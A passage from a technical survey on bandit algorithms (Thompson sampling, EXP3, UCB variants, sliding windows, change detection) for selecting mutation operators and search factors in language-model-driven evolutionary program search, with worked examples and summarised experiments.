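*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the advantage of Thompson sampling over epsilon-greedy with three arms that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000 and two of five. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, so trying it again is unlikely to help find the best arm, while the third could still be the best. Epsilon-greedy would explore the second and third arms equally often.

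Many rewards in search loops are not 0 or 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to record a success with probability equal to the reward, such as 0.7 for a reward of 0.7. This keeps the guarantee but adds noise, which is a problem in a short run.

A Gaussian model uses the rewards directly. If an arm's rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, and the belief before any trials has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the draw comes from a normal distribution with

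$$\text{variance } v_k = \left(\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{n_k}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}\quad\text{and mean } v_k\left(\frac{m}{s^2}+\frac{n_k\hat\mu_k}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

When the initial belief is very vague, the updated belief about arm $k$'s mean reward is close to a normal distribution with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma^2/n_k$. In the case from the table, $\sigma = 0.5$ gives the three arms probabilities of about 53%, 29% and 18% of being chosen next. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the best arm's probability rises to 97%. The assumed noise therefore controls how much the rule explores, as the multiplier does in UCB1, and a designer who sets it too low gets a rule that explores too little. The designer can estimate the noise from the rewards, preferably by pooling all the arms, because four trials of one arm give a poor estimate of its spread.

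With Beta distributions, expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{Kn\ln n}$, up to a constant factor. As with UCB1, the proof assumes that rewards do not change over time, and the bound applies to total reward, so it does not guarantee anything about the best candidate found.

### Rules that adjust probabilities

EXP3 drops the assumption of fixed reward distributions. It works with losses, which here are 1 minus the reward, and starts with equal probabilities. After each trial it divides the loss by the probability $p_k$ with which it had chosen the arm, and adds the result to that arm's running total $L_k$. The next probabilities are

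$$p_k = \frac{e^{-\eta L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}}.$$

The division corrects for some arms being chosen more often than others. If an arm has a 5% chance of being chosen, each observed loss counts twenty times, which makes the running totals right on average but very noisy. With $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(nK)}$, expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2nK\ln K}$, or about 36 in the example. This is far below UCB1's 640 but still above the 20 for random choice. The rule is also slow. If the running totals match their expected values, the probability of choosing the best arm is only 54% halfway through the run.

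EXP3 can perform better in simulations than its reputation as a worst-case method might suggest. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) compared it with UCB1 on two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. EXP3's regret was comparable to or lower than UCB1's in the short run and higher in the long run. The longer experiment lasted ten million rounds.

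EXP3's guarantee compares the rule with the best single arm in hindsight. It does not cover tracking a best arm that keeps changing, which is the purpose of restarts and discounting. It also does not fully cover a search loop, because it compares arms on the same sequence of rewards, and using one arm throughout a search would have produced a different archive and different rewards.

Researchers in operator selection used simpler rules before they turned to bandits. Probability matching keeps a running estimate of each arm's value, $u_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)u_k+\alpha r$, where $r$ is the latest reward and $\alpha$ sets how fast old rewards lose influence. It then makes the probabilities proportional to the values, above a minimum share:

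$$p_k = p_{\min} + (1-Kp_{\min})\frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

With values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and a minimum share of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, so the rule hardly favours the best arm. Adding 10 to every reward would make the shares almost equal, and negative values can produce probabilities below zero. Adaptive pursuit was a response to this sensitivity to scale, according to *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009). It moves the leading arm's probability a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a maximum, and every other arm's towards the minimum:

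$$p_{\text{best}} \leftarrow p_{\text{best}} + \beta(p_{\max}-p_{\text{best}}),\qquad p_k \leftarrow p_k + \beta(p_{\min}-p_k),$$

with $p_{\max} = 1-(K-1)p_{\min}$. Here the maximum is 0.8. If $\beta = 0.2$ and the same arm leads for ten updates, its probability rises from a third to 0.75. It would do the same if the arm led by only 0.001, so adaptive pursuit reacts strongly even to a lead that is mostly luck.

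Neither rule has a general regret guarantee, and *TIDE* (2026) classes both as empirical heuristics, but they can still work well. After preliminary experiments, di Tollo and colleagues chose probability matching for their controller, partly because it has fewer parameters to set.

All these rules use only rewards. *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model choose how to revise a set of written instructions after reading the current failures and the results of earlier revisions. In the paper's ablations, this scored higher than choosing the search strategy with a bandit, at random or on a schedule, and higher than keeping it fixed. The language model had more information than the bandits, so the comparison does not show that it would make better use of rewards alone.

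### Pursuing the maximum

A rule that learns average rewards can settle on the wrong arm when the goal is to find one excellent candidate. Suppose arm A's rewards are normally distributed with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.01, and arm B's with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.20. The expected maximum of 20 normal draws is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 0.52 for A and 0.67 for B. UCB1 would still increasingly favour A, because A has the higher mean.

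The better arm depends on how many trials remain. A has the higher expected maximum with four draws or fewer, and B overtakes it at five. If B instead had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.02, it would need about two million draws to overtake A. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) follows the field's usual approach of assuming that one arm eventually dominates. This focus on the long run is a weakness because that arm may be the wrong choice for the next 200 trials.

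The problem of collecting the largest single reward goes back to work by Cicirello and Smith in 2005 and has two names, the max k-armed bandit and the extreme bandit. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, study a practical version in which each arm is a type of machine-learning model and a trial tests one more configuration of its settings. Their rule, MaxUCB, picks the arm with the highest value of

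$$\max_{s\le n_k} r_{k,s} + \left(\frac{\alpha\ln t}{n_k}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{k,s}$ is the arm's $s$th reward and $\alpha$ controls exploration. Doubling an arm's trials cuts this bonus to about a quarter, whereas UCB1's falls by only about 29%.

The fast decline reflects the data behind MaxUCB, in which most results for a given model type lay close to the best that type could achieve, so a few trials were enough to estimate its maximum. A program search may have arms like this, such as polishing a tight packing. It may also have an arm that gives a poor candidate 19 times in 20 and an excellent one otherwise. MaxUCB could stop choosing such an arm before its first success, unless $\alpha$ is large.

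Theoretical guarantees are weaker when the goal is the best single reward than when it is the highest average. Rezaei Balef and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem that no policy can be guaranteed to perform as well, even in the long run, as one that knows the best arm for the budget and uses it throughout. They avoid this result by assuming that rewards have an upper limit and that many fall near it. Under these assumptions, they prove that the number of trials MaxUCB uses on worse arms grows more slowly than the total number of trials.

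ExpEvolve, the system that turns design ideas into arms, also bases its choices on maximum reward. Its rule gives arm $a$ the score

$$s(a) = \tilde r_{\max}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_{\text{tot}}+1)}{n_a}},\qquad \Pr(a)\propto e^{s(a)},$$

where $N_{\text{tot}}$ is the total number of times the bandit has chosen any arm and $c = 1$. Chen and colleagues call this a soft UCB rule, because a high score raises an arm's probability but does not guarantee its selection. Arms with no trials go first.

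The term $\tilde r_{\max}$ is the arm's maximum reward, corrected for its number of trials. The correction can be large. If two arms have the same normal reward distribution, the expected maximum is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for an arm with 5 trials and 2.16 for an arm with 40. ExpEvolve uses a bootstrap to estimate the amount to subtract, averaging the maxima of many random samples of $n_a$ rewards.

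In the earlier example of two polishes and three fresh layouts, the corrected maxima were 1.08 and 0.62. Adding bonuses of 0.95 and 0.77 gives scores of 2.03 and 1.39, and probabilities of about 65% and 35%. The exponential favors higher scores fairly gently, since an arm that leads another by 1 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The correction treats all arms as if they shared one distribution, so it removes the average advantage an arm gets from being tried more often but doesn't show whether a particular high score was lucky.

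### Choosing for a whole batch

Search loops often generate 10 or 20 candidates at once to save time. The averages and counts don't change until the evaluator has scored the batch, so a deterministic rule picks the same arm for every candidate in it. In the UCB1 example, a batch of ten would go entirely to the worst arm, raising its count from 4 to 14 and adding no data on the other arms. If that batch were the last of the run, its results could not guide any later choices.

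Randomised rules can spread a batch across arms because they draw an arm separately for each candidate. With $\sigma = 0.5$, Gaussian Thompson sampling would give the three arms about 5, 3 and 2 of the ten trials on average. A randomised rule can still concentrate a batch when one arm is far ahead. For example, an adaptive-pursuit rule that chooses the leading arm with 80% probability would send all ten candidates to that arm about one time in nine.

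UCB1 can also handle batches if the loop counts each planned trial immediately but leaves the arm's average unchanged until the reward arrives. Each planned trial then shrinks that arm's bonus. Starting from the values in the table, this version would give the three arms 2, 4 and 4 of the next ten trials.

ExpEvolve also uses random draws. Its control group leaves the bandit 4 of the 10 places in a small batch and 12 of the 20 in a larger one. Larger batches give the bandit more trials but fewer chances to revise its choices. Chen and colleagues also cap the number of places that arms can take in one generation and use the rest for random exploration.

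### When a good arm starves

An arm starves when a few unlucky trials make its average so low that the rule stops choosing it, and without new trials the average cannot recover. Suppose arm X succeeds 30% of the time and arm Y 20%. There is a 24% chance that X fails all of its first four trials. If that happens, a rule that always picks the highest average would stay with Y once Y had one success.

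UCB1 with its full bonus avoids this mistake. If Y has succeeded 10 times in 50 trials, X's total is 1.41 against 0.60 for Y, so X gets the next trial. With a tenth of the bonus, the totals are 0.14 and 0.24, so Y gets the next trial. If Y's average stays at 0.2, X is not tested again until about trial 4,800. The multiplier that kept UCB1 from wasting trials on the worst of three arms therefore makes it abandon the better of these two. Thompson sampling with the Beta model would still pick X about 32% of the time.

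The loop can reveal starvation if it records how many trials each arm has had and when it last had one. In the example, X's count would stay at 4 while Y's kept rising. Counts from one run can't distinguish starvation from a rule rightly dropping a poor arm, because both produce this pattern. Comparing runs with different seeds gives better evidence. If an arm gets 4 trials in some seeds and 150 in others, the difference is probably due to luck in the early trials.

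The standard protection is a minimum share for every arm, like $p_{\min}$ in probability matching. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026), a system that searches for formulas to fit data, keeps a minimum probability for each of its four operators so that the bandit can rediscover one that did badly earlier. *EPOCH* multiplies each operator's preset weight by a factor that depends on how the operator's estimated quality compares with the average, limits this factor to between ½ and 2, and then adds a minimum probability. With three operators and equal preset weights, the limits on the factor alone would give each operator at least 11% of the trials.

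The bonus can instead depend on how long ago an arm was last tried. Di Tollo and colleagues describe such a rule, designed for operators that join partway through a run. A bonus based on trial counts would give a new operator many trials in a row to catch up, even if that operator suited the current stage badly.

A minimum share of 5% gives each arm at least ten trials on average in a run of 200. An arm that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten trials, but an arm that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 40% chance. The minimum reserves 10% of the run for arms other than the favourite when there are three arms, and 45% when there are ten. With that many arms, removing some may help more than adjusting the rule.

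## Keeping up when the best intervention changes during the run

Standard bandit rules estimate an arm's value from all its trials, so a reward from trial 5 still counts fully at trial 150. This makes sense only if the arm's expected reward stays the same, but in an evolutionary search it often shifts. Large changes tend to help early in the run and fine adjustments late, improvements get harder to find as the best score so far rises, and repeated use of an arm can exhaust the improvements it offers.

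The bandit has to forget old trials only when one arm overtakes another. If all the arms' rewards fall together, the best arm remains the best.

### How arms drift

The value of some arms drifts as the search progresses, whether or not the bandit uses them. Simonides (2026) measured this in a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, *Prompting strategies for mutation and crossover operators in LLM based evolutionary algorithms*, using LLaMEA, a system in which a language model writes optimisation algorithms. The thesis compares ten operators, each a one-sentence instruction. Six change one parent and four work from two or three. Simonides applied each operator about 300 times to programs from finished runs and compared each child with its best parent.

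With the model Qwen3-Coder, the instruction to simplify a program gave the best average result for parents in every score range below 0.75. Above 0.75, the instruction to simplify and recombine two programs overtook it. The average child then scored 0.227 below its best parent, against 0.321 below for plain simplification. Simonides also counted new bests in 48 complete runs:

| Instruction | Parents | Uses | New bests per 100 uses | The same, once the best-so-far exceeded 0.80 |
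|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 1 | 1,483 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Simplify | 1 | 2,581 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Write something different | 1 | 921 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Combine two programs | 2 | 1,658 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Simplify and recombine two programs | 2 | 1,694 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

As the scores rose, the instruction to combine programs held up much better than the instruction to change one program. But combining led both over the whole run and in its later part, so these counts show a widening gap rather than a change in which instruction was best.

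Other arms become less effective with use. Plain simplification was one of the strongest instructions in the isolated tests, but in complete runs it produced fewer new bests per use than plain refinement. Simonides's likely explanation is that a program simplified several times has little left to simplify, whereas some of the test programs came from runs that had never used simplification. If so, the decline is due to the state of the programs rather than the instruction, and the arm should recover when other arms add new code. The thesis did not test this directly.

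An arm can also improve with use. Suppose one arm is an instruction to try simulated annealing (a search method that sometimes accepts worse solutions), and its first trials yield crude programs that later trials can refine. Its reward starts at 0.1, rises by 0.1 with each use until it reaches 0.8, and then stays there. A rival arm always gives 0.5. After three trials each, the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, so a rule that explores little would drop the improving arm, even though over 20 trials that arm would earn 13.2 in total and its rival 10.

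Forgetting an arm's early failures helps only if the arm gets enough trials to start succeeding. A designer who expects arms to improve after early failures can give each one a block of, for example, eight trials, start each trial from the arm's own best program, and judge the arm by the last few rewards in the block.

### Giving old trials less weight

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the last $w$ trials of the run. In Simonides's version, the bandit picks the arm with the highest value of

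$$\hat\mu_k + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln \min(t,w)}{n_k}},$$

where the average $\hat\mu_k$ and the count $n_k$ cover only trials inside the window, $t$ is the trial number and $c$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. When a new trial enters a full window, the oldest one leaves. An arm that the bandit ignores therefore loses its old trials one by one, and its bonus grows. Once it has none left, the bandit must try it again.

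Discounting reduces the weight of old trials gradually. After each trial, the bandit multiplies every arm's reward total $s_k$ and count $n_k$ by a factor $g$ slightly below 1, and then adds the new reward and a count of 1 to the arm it used. The next choice is the arm with the highest

$$\frac{s_k}{n_k} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_k}},$$

where $N$ is the sum of the discounted counts. With $g = 0.95$, the total weight of all past trials approaches $1/(1-g) = 20$. If an arm with a count of 8 goes unused for 20 trials, its count falls to 2.9 and its bonus grows by about two thirds, while its average stays the same.

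*AGAR* (Li, Ge et al., 2026), a system that applies ideas from reinforcement learning to program evolution, implements this discounted rule. Its two arms are exploiting and exploring rather than prompt operators. According to the appendix, the bandit was off in every reported run, so the system's good results are not evidence for discounting.

In ordinary Thompson sampling, the parameters of an arm's Beta distribution, $a_k$ for successes and $b_k$ for failures, grow with every use, so the distribution keeps getting narrower. Dynamic Thompson sampling sets a cap $C$ on their sum. In *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D*, the update works as follows:

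1. If $a_k + b_k$ is below $C$, add 1 to $a_k$ or $b_k$ as usual.
2. Otherwise, add 1 in the same way and then multiply both parameters by $C/(C+1)$, which brings their sum back to $C$.

With a cap of 100 on $a + b$, an arm at $a = 60$ and $b = 40$ moves to 59.4 and 40.6 after a failure. Each further use of the arm shrinks the weight of that failure by about 1%. An arm's old results lose weight only when it is used, so the estimate for an unused arm doesn't become less certain over time, whereas it would with a window or discounting. The cap keeps some uncertainty in every estimate, but the rule may be slow to return to an arm that improved while unused.

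To compare these rules, suppose an arm has averaged 0.6 over 50 uses when its expected reward drops to 0.2, while the next-best arm's expected reward is 0.45. The table shows how many more uses it takes for each rule's estimate of the first arm to fall below 0.45, assuming the bandit uses that arm every time and each reward equals its expected value.

| Memory | Further uses needed |
|---|---|
| All trials | 31 |
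| Window of 20 trials | 8 |
| Discounting with $g = 0.95$ | 9 |
| Thompson sampling, cap of 20 | 10 |
| Thompson sampling, cap of 100 | 31 |

The cap of 100 has no effect because the arm has had fewer than 98 uses. In a run of 200 trials with ten arms, most arms would never reach the cap.

### Restarting when a test detects a change

The dynamic multi-armed bandit keeps all trials until a statistical test signals a change, and then clears every arm's record and restarts UCB1. The test, called Page-Hinkley, adds up how far recent rewards have fallen below the arm's average. To detect a decline, the bandit updates a running sum after each use of the arm:

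$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (r_t - \bar r_t + \delta),$$

where $m_0 = 0$, $r_t$ is the arm's latest reward and $\bar r_t$ is the average of its rewards so far, including the latest. The small allowance $\delta$ makes the sum drift upwards while nothing has changed. The bandit also stores the highest value $M_t$ that the sum has reached, and signals a change when the gap $M_t - m_t$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$.

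In this example, $\delta = 0.05$ and the arm gets worse at its fifth use.

| Use | Reward | Average so far | $m_t$ | $M_t$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.42 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.58 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
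| 8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | −0.81 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of $\lambda = 0.5$, the bandit restarts after the sixth use, which gives the second low reward. A threshold of 0.9 would delay the restart until the eighth use, and a threshold of 0.2 would trigger it after a single low reward, which might be bad luck.

The test works well for clear drops in frequent rewards, but poorly when an arm succeeds only once in 20 trials. If that arm stops succeeding, its rewards fall below their average by at most about 0.05 per trial. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the test then needs at least 13 failures to detect the change, but an arm that hasn't changed has a 51% chance of failing 13 times in a row. Raising the threshold $\lambda$ reduces false alarms but delays detection further.

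Restarts are also wasteful in short runs. With ten arms, trying each one again takes ten trials, or 5% of a 200-trial run, and the restart deletes good estimates along with outdated ones. The test can't detect an improvement in an unused arm, because that arm produces no rewards. The bandit would find the improvement only through exploration or after another arm triggers a restart.

According to *Operator Selection using Improved Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandit*, updating after every use of an operator can create positive feedback and hinders parallel evaluation. A loop that evaluates candidates in batches can avoid this by giving the change-detection test each arm's average reward for the batch. Researchers still use the restarting bandit. *A Reinforcement-learning-based Column Generation Algorithm for Integrated Operating Room Planning and Scheduling* (2026) uses it to choose mutation operators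 in a genetic algorithm that plans surgery.

### Experiments on operator selection before language models

The restarting bandit comes from *Adaptive Operator Selection with Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2008), by DaCosta and colleagues. They tuned it and compared it with probability matching and adaptive pursuit on artificial rewards. Sankaran and McConky identify the reward scenarios as Boolean, Uniform and Outlier in *Rethinking Selection in Generational Genetic Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024). In the Boolean scenario, an operator earns either a fixed reward or nothing. The Uniform scenario draws rewards from overlapping ranges and reassigns the ranges to different operators from time to time.

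DaCosta and colleagues found that the restarting bandit beat the other methods on a scenario from earlier research, but the basic bandit did best on another. Sankaran and McConky report that plain UCB1 was enough on the Boolean scenario. A likely reason is that all-or-nothing rewards vary so much that a real change is hard to tell from chance.

Some arms wear out with use, which sudden changes at fixed times model poorly. Goëffon, Lardeux and Saubion (2014), in *Simulating Non Stationary Operators in Search Algorithms*, therefore simulated operators that decline with use and recover with rest. The reward for a useful operator is 1 minus the share of the last $w$ trials that used it, and the reward for a useless one is always 0. With $w = 4$, a useful operator that was used in three of the last four trials has a next reward of 0.25. The table shows scores over 1,000 trials with eight operators,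 for some of the cases tested. The "look-ahead" column comes from a policy that is given every operator's next reward and picks the operator with the highest.

| Useful operators | $w$ | Uniform | Epsilon-greedy | UCB1 | Probability matching | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 130 | 57 | 86 | 249 | 476 |
| 1 | 2 | 130 | 57 | 116 | 245 | 324 |
| 2 | 4 | 244 | 415 | 566 | 471 | 608 |
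| 4 | 4 | 469 | 487 | 836 | 660 | 906 |
| 8 | 8 | 885 | 708 | 935 | 882 | 975 |

UCB1 usually beat uniform choice by a wide margin, even though it does not forget old rewards. Its exploration bonus makes it alternate between the useful operators, which gives each one time to recover. Epsilon-greedy keeps choosing the operator with the highest current estimate, and it did worse than uniform choice when all eight operators were useful. Goëffon and colleagues also tried the Page-Hinkley restarts, which did not help because the rewards changed constantly.

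The scores for uniform choice are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 80 runs. With one useful operator, uniform choice averages only 109. UCB1 scored 116 in every run in the second row, so it would beat a typical uniform run there, and uniform choice would keep its advantage only in the first row.

In the same year, di Tollo and colleagues tested adaptive choice on a real search problem, satisfiability. The task is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula holds, and the score is the number of clauses left unsatisfied. They used 20 crossover operators, 32 problems and 30 runs per problem. Their controller chose operators by probability matching, with rewards based on how an operator changed the quality and diversity of the population. They compared it with uniform choice and with fixed rates set in advance by the automatic tuning program ParamILS.

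When the reward gave quality and diversity equal weight, the controller's best run beat the best uniform run on 20 problems, tied on four and lost on eight. Against the tuned rates, it won on 19, tied on three and lost on ten. Most of its losses were on randomly generated formulas and graph-colouring problems. Keeping the same selection rule but rewarding quality alone raised its wins to at least 29 against each rival.

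Di Tollo and colleagues improved results further by changing the reward when the search stagnated. After 200 steps without improvement, the controller switched to rewarding only diversity. It switched back to rewarding only quality when the population's entropy, their measure of diversity, fell below 0.9. This version satisfied every clause in all 13 problems about finding one graph inside another, compared with six when the controller always rewarded quality.

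The 2020 test of dynamic Thompson sampling used 19 problems with several objectives, 31 runs per problem and a cap of 100. The new algorithm did better than an earlier bandit-based one on 17 problems and about equally well on the other two, measured by distance from the ideal solutions. It also beat three other algorithms on 13, 14 and 19 problems. But it chose among five operators, while the earlier bandit had only four of them, and the study didn't test random choice among the same five. The fifth operator may therefore explain some of the improvement. The runs were also long, with 25,000 or 300,000 evaluations, so each operator was used an average of at least 5,000 times.

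### Prompt operators in short runs

Simonides provides a more direct test for language-model loops. It compares eight strategies for choosing among the ten instructions, with six LLaMEA runs per strategy and 400 evaluations per run. Four of the strategies are UCB bandits with windows of 30, 60, 120 and 400 trials. The 400-trial window covers the whole run, so that bandit never discards old results.

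Three strategies favoured the instructions that had ranked higher in the isolated tests before the runs, using a separate ranking for each range of parent scores. They did not update these rankings during the run. In the mildest version, each instruction was 1.3 times as likely to be chosen as the one ranked just below it.

The last column of the table gives the lead over random choice in standard errors, calculated from the six final scores. A lead below about two standard errors could easily be luck.

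| Strategy | Mean final score | Lead over random, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.830 | – |
| UCB, window of 400 | 0.845 | 1.0 |
| UCB, window of 120 | 0.824 | −0.8 |
| UCB, window of 60 | 0.840 | 0.9 |
| UCB, window of 30 | 0.842 | 1.4 |
| Mild preference from earlier tests | 0.847 | 1.8 |

No bandit clearly beat random choice, and scores did not consistently rise or fall with window length. The exploration coefficient also varied between the bandits, from 0.9 to 1.2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the window. A schedule fixed in advance had the highest mean, but it relied on data from at least 3,000 extra trials, more than seven times the length of a run.

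In the shortest window, 30 trials spread evenly over ten arms give each arm three trials and a bonus of about 1.28. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus largely determines which arm is chosen. Simonides found that this bandit chose almost uniformly later in the run, so its lead over random choice is unlikely to come from learning which instructions were best.

The older experiments don't carry over easily to runs that use prompt operators. Prompt operators change in value, as classical operators do, but the satisfiability runs had 100,000 steps to learn about 20 operators, while LLaMEA had 400 evaluations for ten. If only new bests earned a reward, it would take about 280 uses each of simplifying and recombining (3.6% success) and of simplifying alone (1.0%) to separate their success rates by two standard errors. Using all ten operators that many times would take about seven runs.

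### How much to remember

A shorter memory lets the bandit respond to changes sooner but makes its estimates noisier. If a window of $w$ trials is spread evenly over $K$ arms and single rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, each arm's average has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{K/w}$. With ten arms, cutting the window from 120 trials to 30 doubles the error from $0.29\sigma$ to $0.58\sigma$. If the arms aren't changing, the shorter window adds this noise without any benefit.

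A window of about ten trials per arm is a reasonable starting point, as long as the window is no more than a third of the budget. Ten trials each are usually enough to distinguish two arms whose mean rewards differ by one standard deviation. Limiting the window to a third of the budget leaves time to learn the first ranking, notice a change and benefit from the new ranking.

| Arms | Window | Smallest budget |
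|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 6 | 60 | 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 20 | 200 | 600 |

A window of length $w$ is equivalent to a discount factor of $g = 1 - 1/w$, which is 0.99 for a window of 100. For dynamic Thompson sampling, the cap equivalent to that window is about 10, because the cap applies to each arm separately.

This rule comes from arithmetic, and the little direct evidence does not support it. For Simonides's ten arms, the rule gives a window of 100. The nearest window tested, 120, had the lowest mean of all eight strategies, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rule also assumes fairly large differences between arms. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires a window four times as long, or 400 trials for ten arms.

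Forgetting old results is unlikely to help when the budget is too small for the window. With 200 trials and ten arms, a designer can merge similar arms until about six remain, or keep the results of all trials and guarantee each arm a minimum share. If earlier runs show that combining programs helps late in a run, the designer can schedule a phase for it by hand, without using trials to relearn this.

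## Choosing which measured property of the solution to push

Outcome-level factors are specific to one task, unlike operators such as "simplify" or "combine two programs", which work on any task. On circle packing, a factor might be how much of the square the circles cover or how unequal their radii are. In CausalEvolve (Chen et al.), a component called CausalPlanner uses a bandit to choose which factor to push and in which direction.

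### From factors to arms

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, a language model reads the task description and the format of a program's output, such as a list of circle centres and radii. It names several factors and writes code that computes each one from the output.
2. Each factor $m$ gives two arms, $(m, +1)$ for pushing it up and $(m, -1)$ for pushing it down.
3. When the bandit chooses $(m, d)$, the loop sorts the archive by $m \times d$, highest first, and takes the inspiration programs from the top of the list.
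4. The score of the child written with these inspirations determines the arm's reward.
5. The bandit picks arms at random for $K$ trials, uses the currently best arm for the next $K$, and repeats the cycle.

The arm determines only the inspirations. *ShinkaEvolve* explains that in the baseline system these are a mix of top-scoring programs and random ones from the archive. Chen and colleagues do not state $K$, the reward's discount $\tau$ or the number of inspirations. They also do not define "currently best", which most naturally means having the highest average reward.

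For circle packing, the language model produced seven factors, which give 14 arms:

| Factor | What the code computes |
|---|---|
| Density | Share of the square that the circles cover |
| Centre spread | Average distance from a circle's centre to the middle of the square |
| Radius variation | Standard deviation of the radii divided by their mean |
| Neighbour distance | Distance to the nearest other centre divided by the circle's own radius, averaged over circles |
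| Large-circle margin | Average gap between the nearest wall and each circle of above-average size |
| Pairwise product | Sum of $r_i r_j$ over all pairs of circles |
| Centroid distance variance | Variance of the distances from the centres to their common centroid |

CausalEvolve's other three tasks have fewer factors. The Hadamard task, with four factors, is to fill a 29-by-29 matrix with +1s and −1s to maximize the absolute value of its determinant. The autocorrelation task, with six, is to find a non-negative function that scores well on a ratio computed from the function's convolution with itself. The third task is to design an agent that answers questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This task's five factors include the share of answers in the required format and the accuracy per unit of cost.

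### One turn on the circle task

Suppose the archive holds four simple packings of 26 circles, whose values follow from geometry:

| Program | Score | Density | Radius variation | Pairwise product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5×5 grid, one circle in a gap | 2.541 | 0.791 | 0.12 | 3.10 |
| B: 4×4 grid, ten circles in gaps | 2.497 | 0.864 | 0.38 | 2.98 |
| C: 3×3 grid, 17 circles in gaps | 2.242 | 0.900 | 0.69 | 2.37 |
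| D: 6×6 grid with ten empty cells | 2.167 | 0.567 | 0 | 2.26 |

The bandit chooses to push density up, and each prompt has room for two inspirations. Sorting the solutions from highest density to lowest gives C, B, A, D, so the prompt shows C and B. If the bandit had chosen to push density down, the prompt would have shown D and A.

The loop draws A as the parent, so it gives the language model a regular grid to improve, along with two layouts that fill the gaps between large circles with small ones. Suppose the model writes a child with more varied radii, which scores 2.560 and has a density of 0.820. With $\tau = 0.95$, the threshold is $0.95 \times 2.541 = 2.414$, and the arm receives a reward of $2.560 - 2.414 = 0.146$.

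The sort ignores the score, so C heads the density list even though it is one of the worst programs in the archive. Until some program covers more than 90% of the square, every use of this arm will show the model the same poor example. A simple remedy is to sort only the higher-scoring half of the archive.

### Factors that repeat the score or each other

The pairwise product ranks the four programs in the same order as the score. This is hardly a coincidence, because

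$$\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(s^2 - \sum_i r_i^2\Big),$$

where $s$ is the score. In a good packing $s^2$ is about 6.5 and the sum of squared radii only about 0.25, so the product depends almost entirely on the score. Pushing it up amounts to showing the top scorers, and pushing it down shows the worst programs. One Hadamard factor, the logarithm of the absolute determinant, ranks programs exactly as the score does.

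Other factors duplicate each other. Two of the autocorrelation factors, the share of the function's mass near the centre and the share in the tails, always add up to 1. Raising one is the same as lowering the other, so the four arms for raising or lowering them produce only two different orderings. Random choice then picks each of these orderings twice as often as any other, and the bandit splits the evidence about each one between two arms.

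A factor can also vary without the score changing. Reversing all the signs in one row of a Hadamard matrix candidate leaves the absolute determinant unchanged, but it changes two of the factors, the share of +1s and usually the variance of the row sums. In the autocorrelation problem, the smoothness factor is the average jump between neighbouring values, so multiplying the function by ten makes the factor ten times as large while the score stays the same. Sorting programs by this factor may mostly sort them by an arbitrary choice of scale.

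A designer can find most of these problems before the bandit starts. Once the archive holds 20 or 30 programs, the loop can compute the rank correlation of each factor with the score and with every other factor. The designer can then drop any factor that correlates almost perfectly with the score or with a factor that is being kept. Dropping one factor removes two arms and leaves more trials for the rest.

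### Half of the trials are random

Step 5 alternates between exploring and exploiting on a fixed schedule. Results influence which arm the bandit exploits, but not how much it explores. About half of the trials go to random arms, even if one arm has been far ahead since the start. This is similar to epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, except that the random trials come in blocks.

In a circle-packing run of 200 steps, about 100 random trials are spread over 14 arms, so each arm gets roughly seven. The AIME run has 80 steps and ten arms, so each arm gets about four random trials. These samples are small for choosing the best arm. If all 14 arms were equally good and single rewards had a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest of 14 averages over seven trials would still be about $0.64\sigma$ above the true mean by chance.

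The block length $K$ also matters. With $K = 10$, the first random block tries only about seven of the 14 arms, most of them once or twice, and the next ten trials all go to whichever did best. With $K = 50$, the first random block tries each arm three or four times on average, but a 200-step run has room for only two exploiting blocks.

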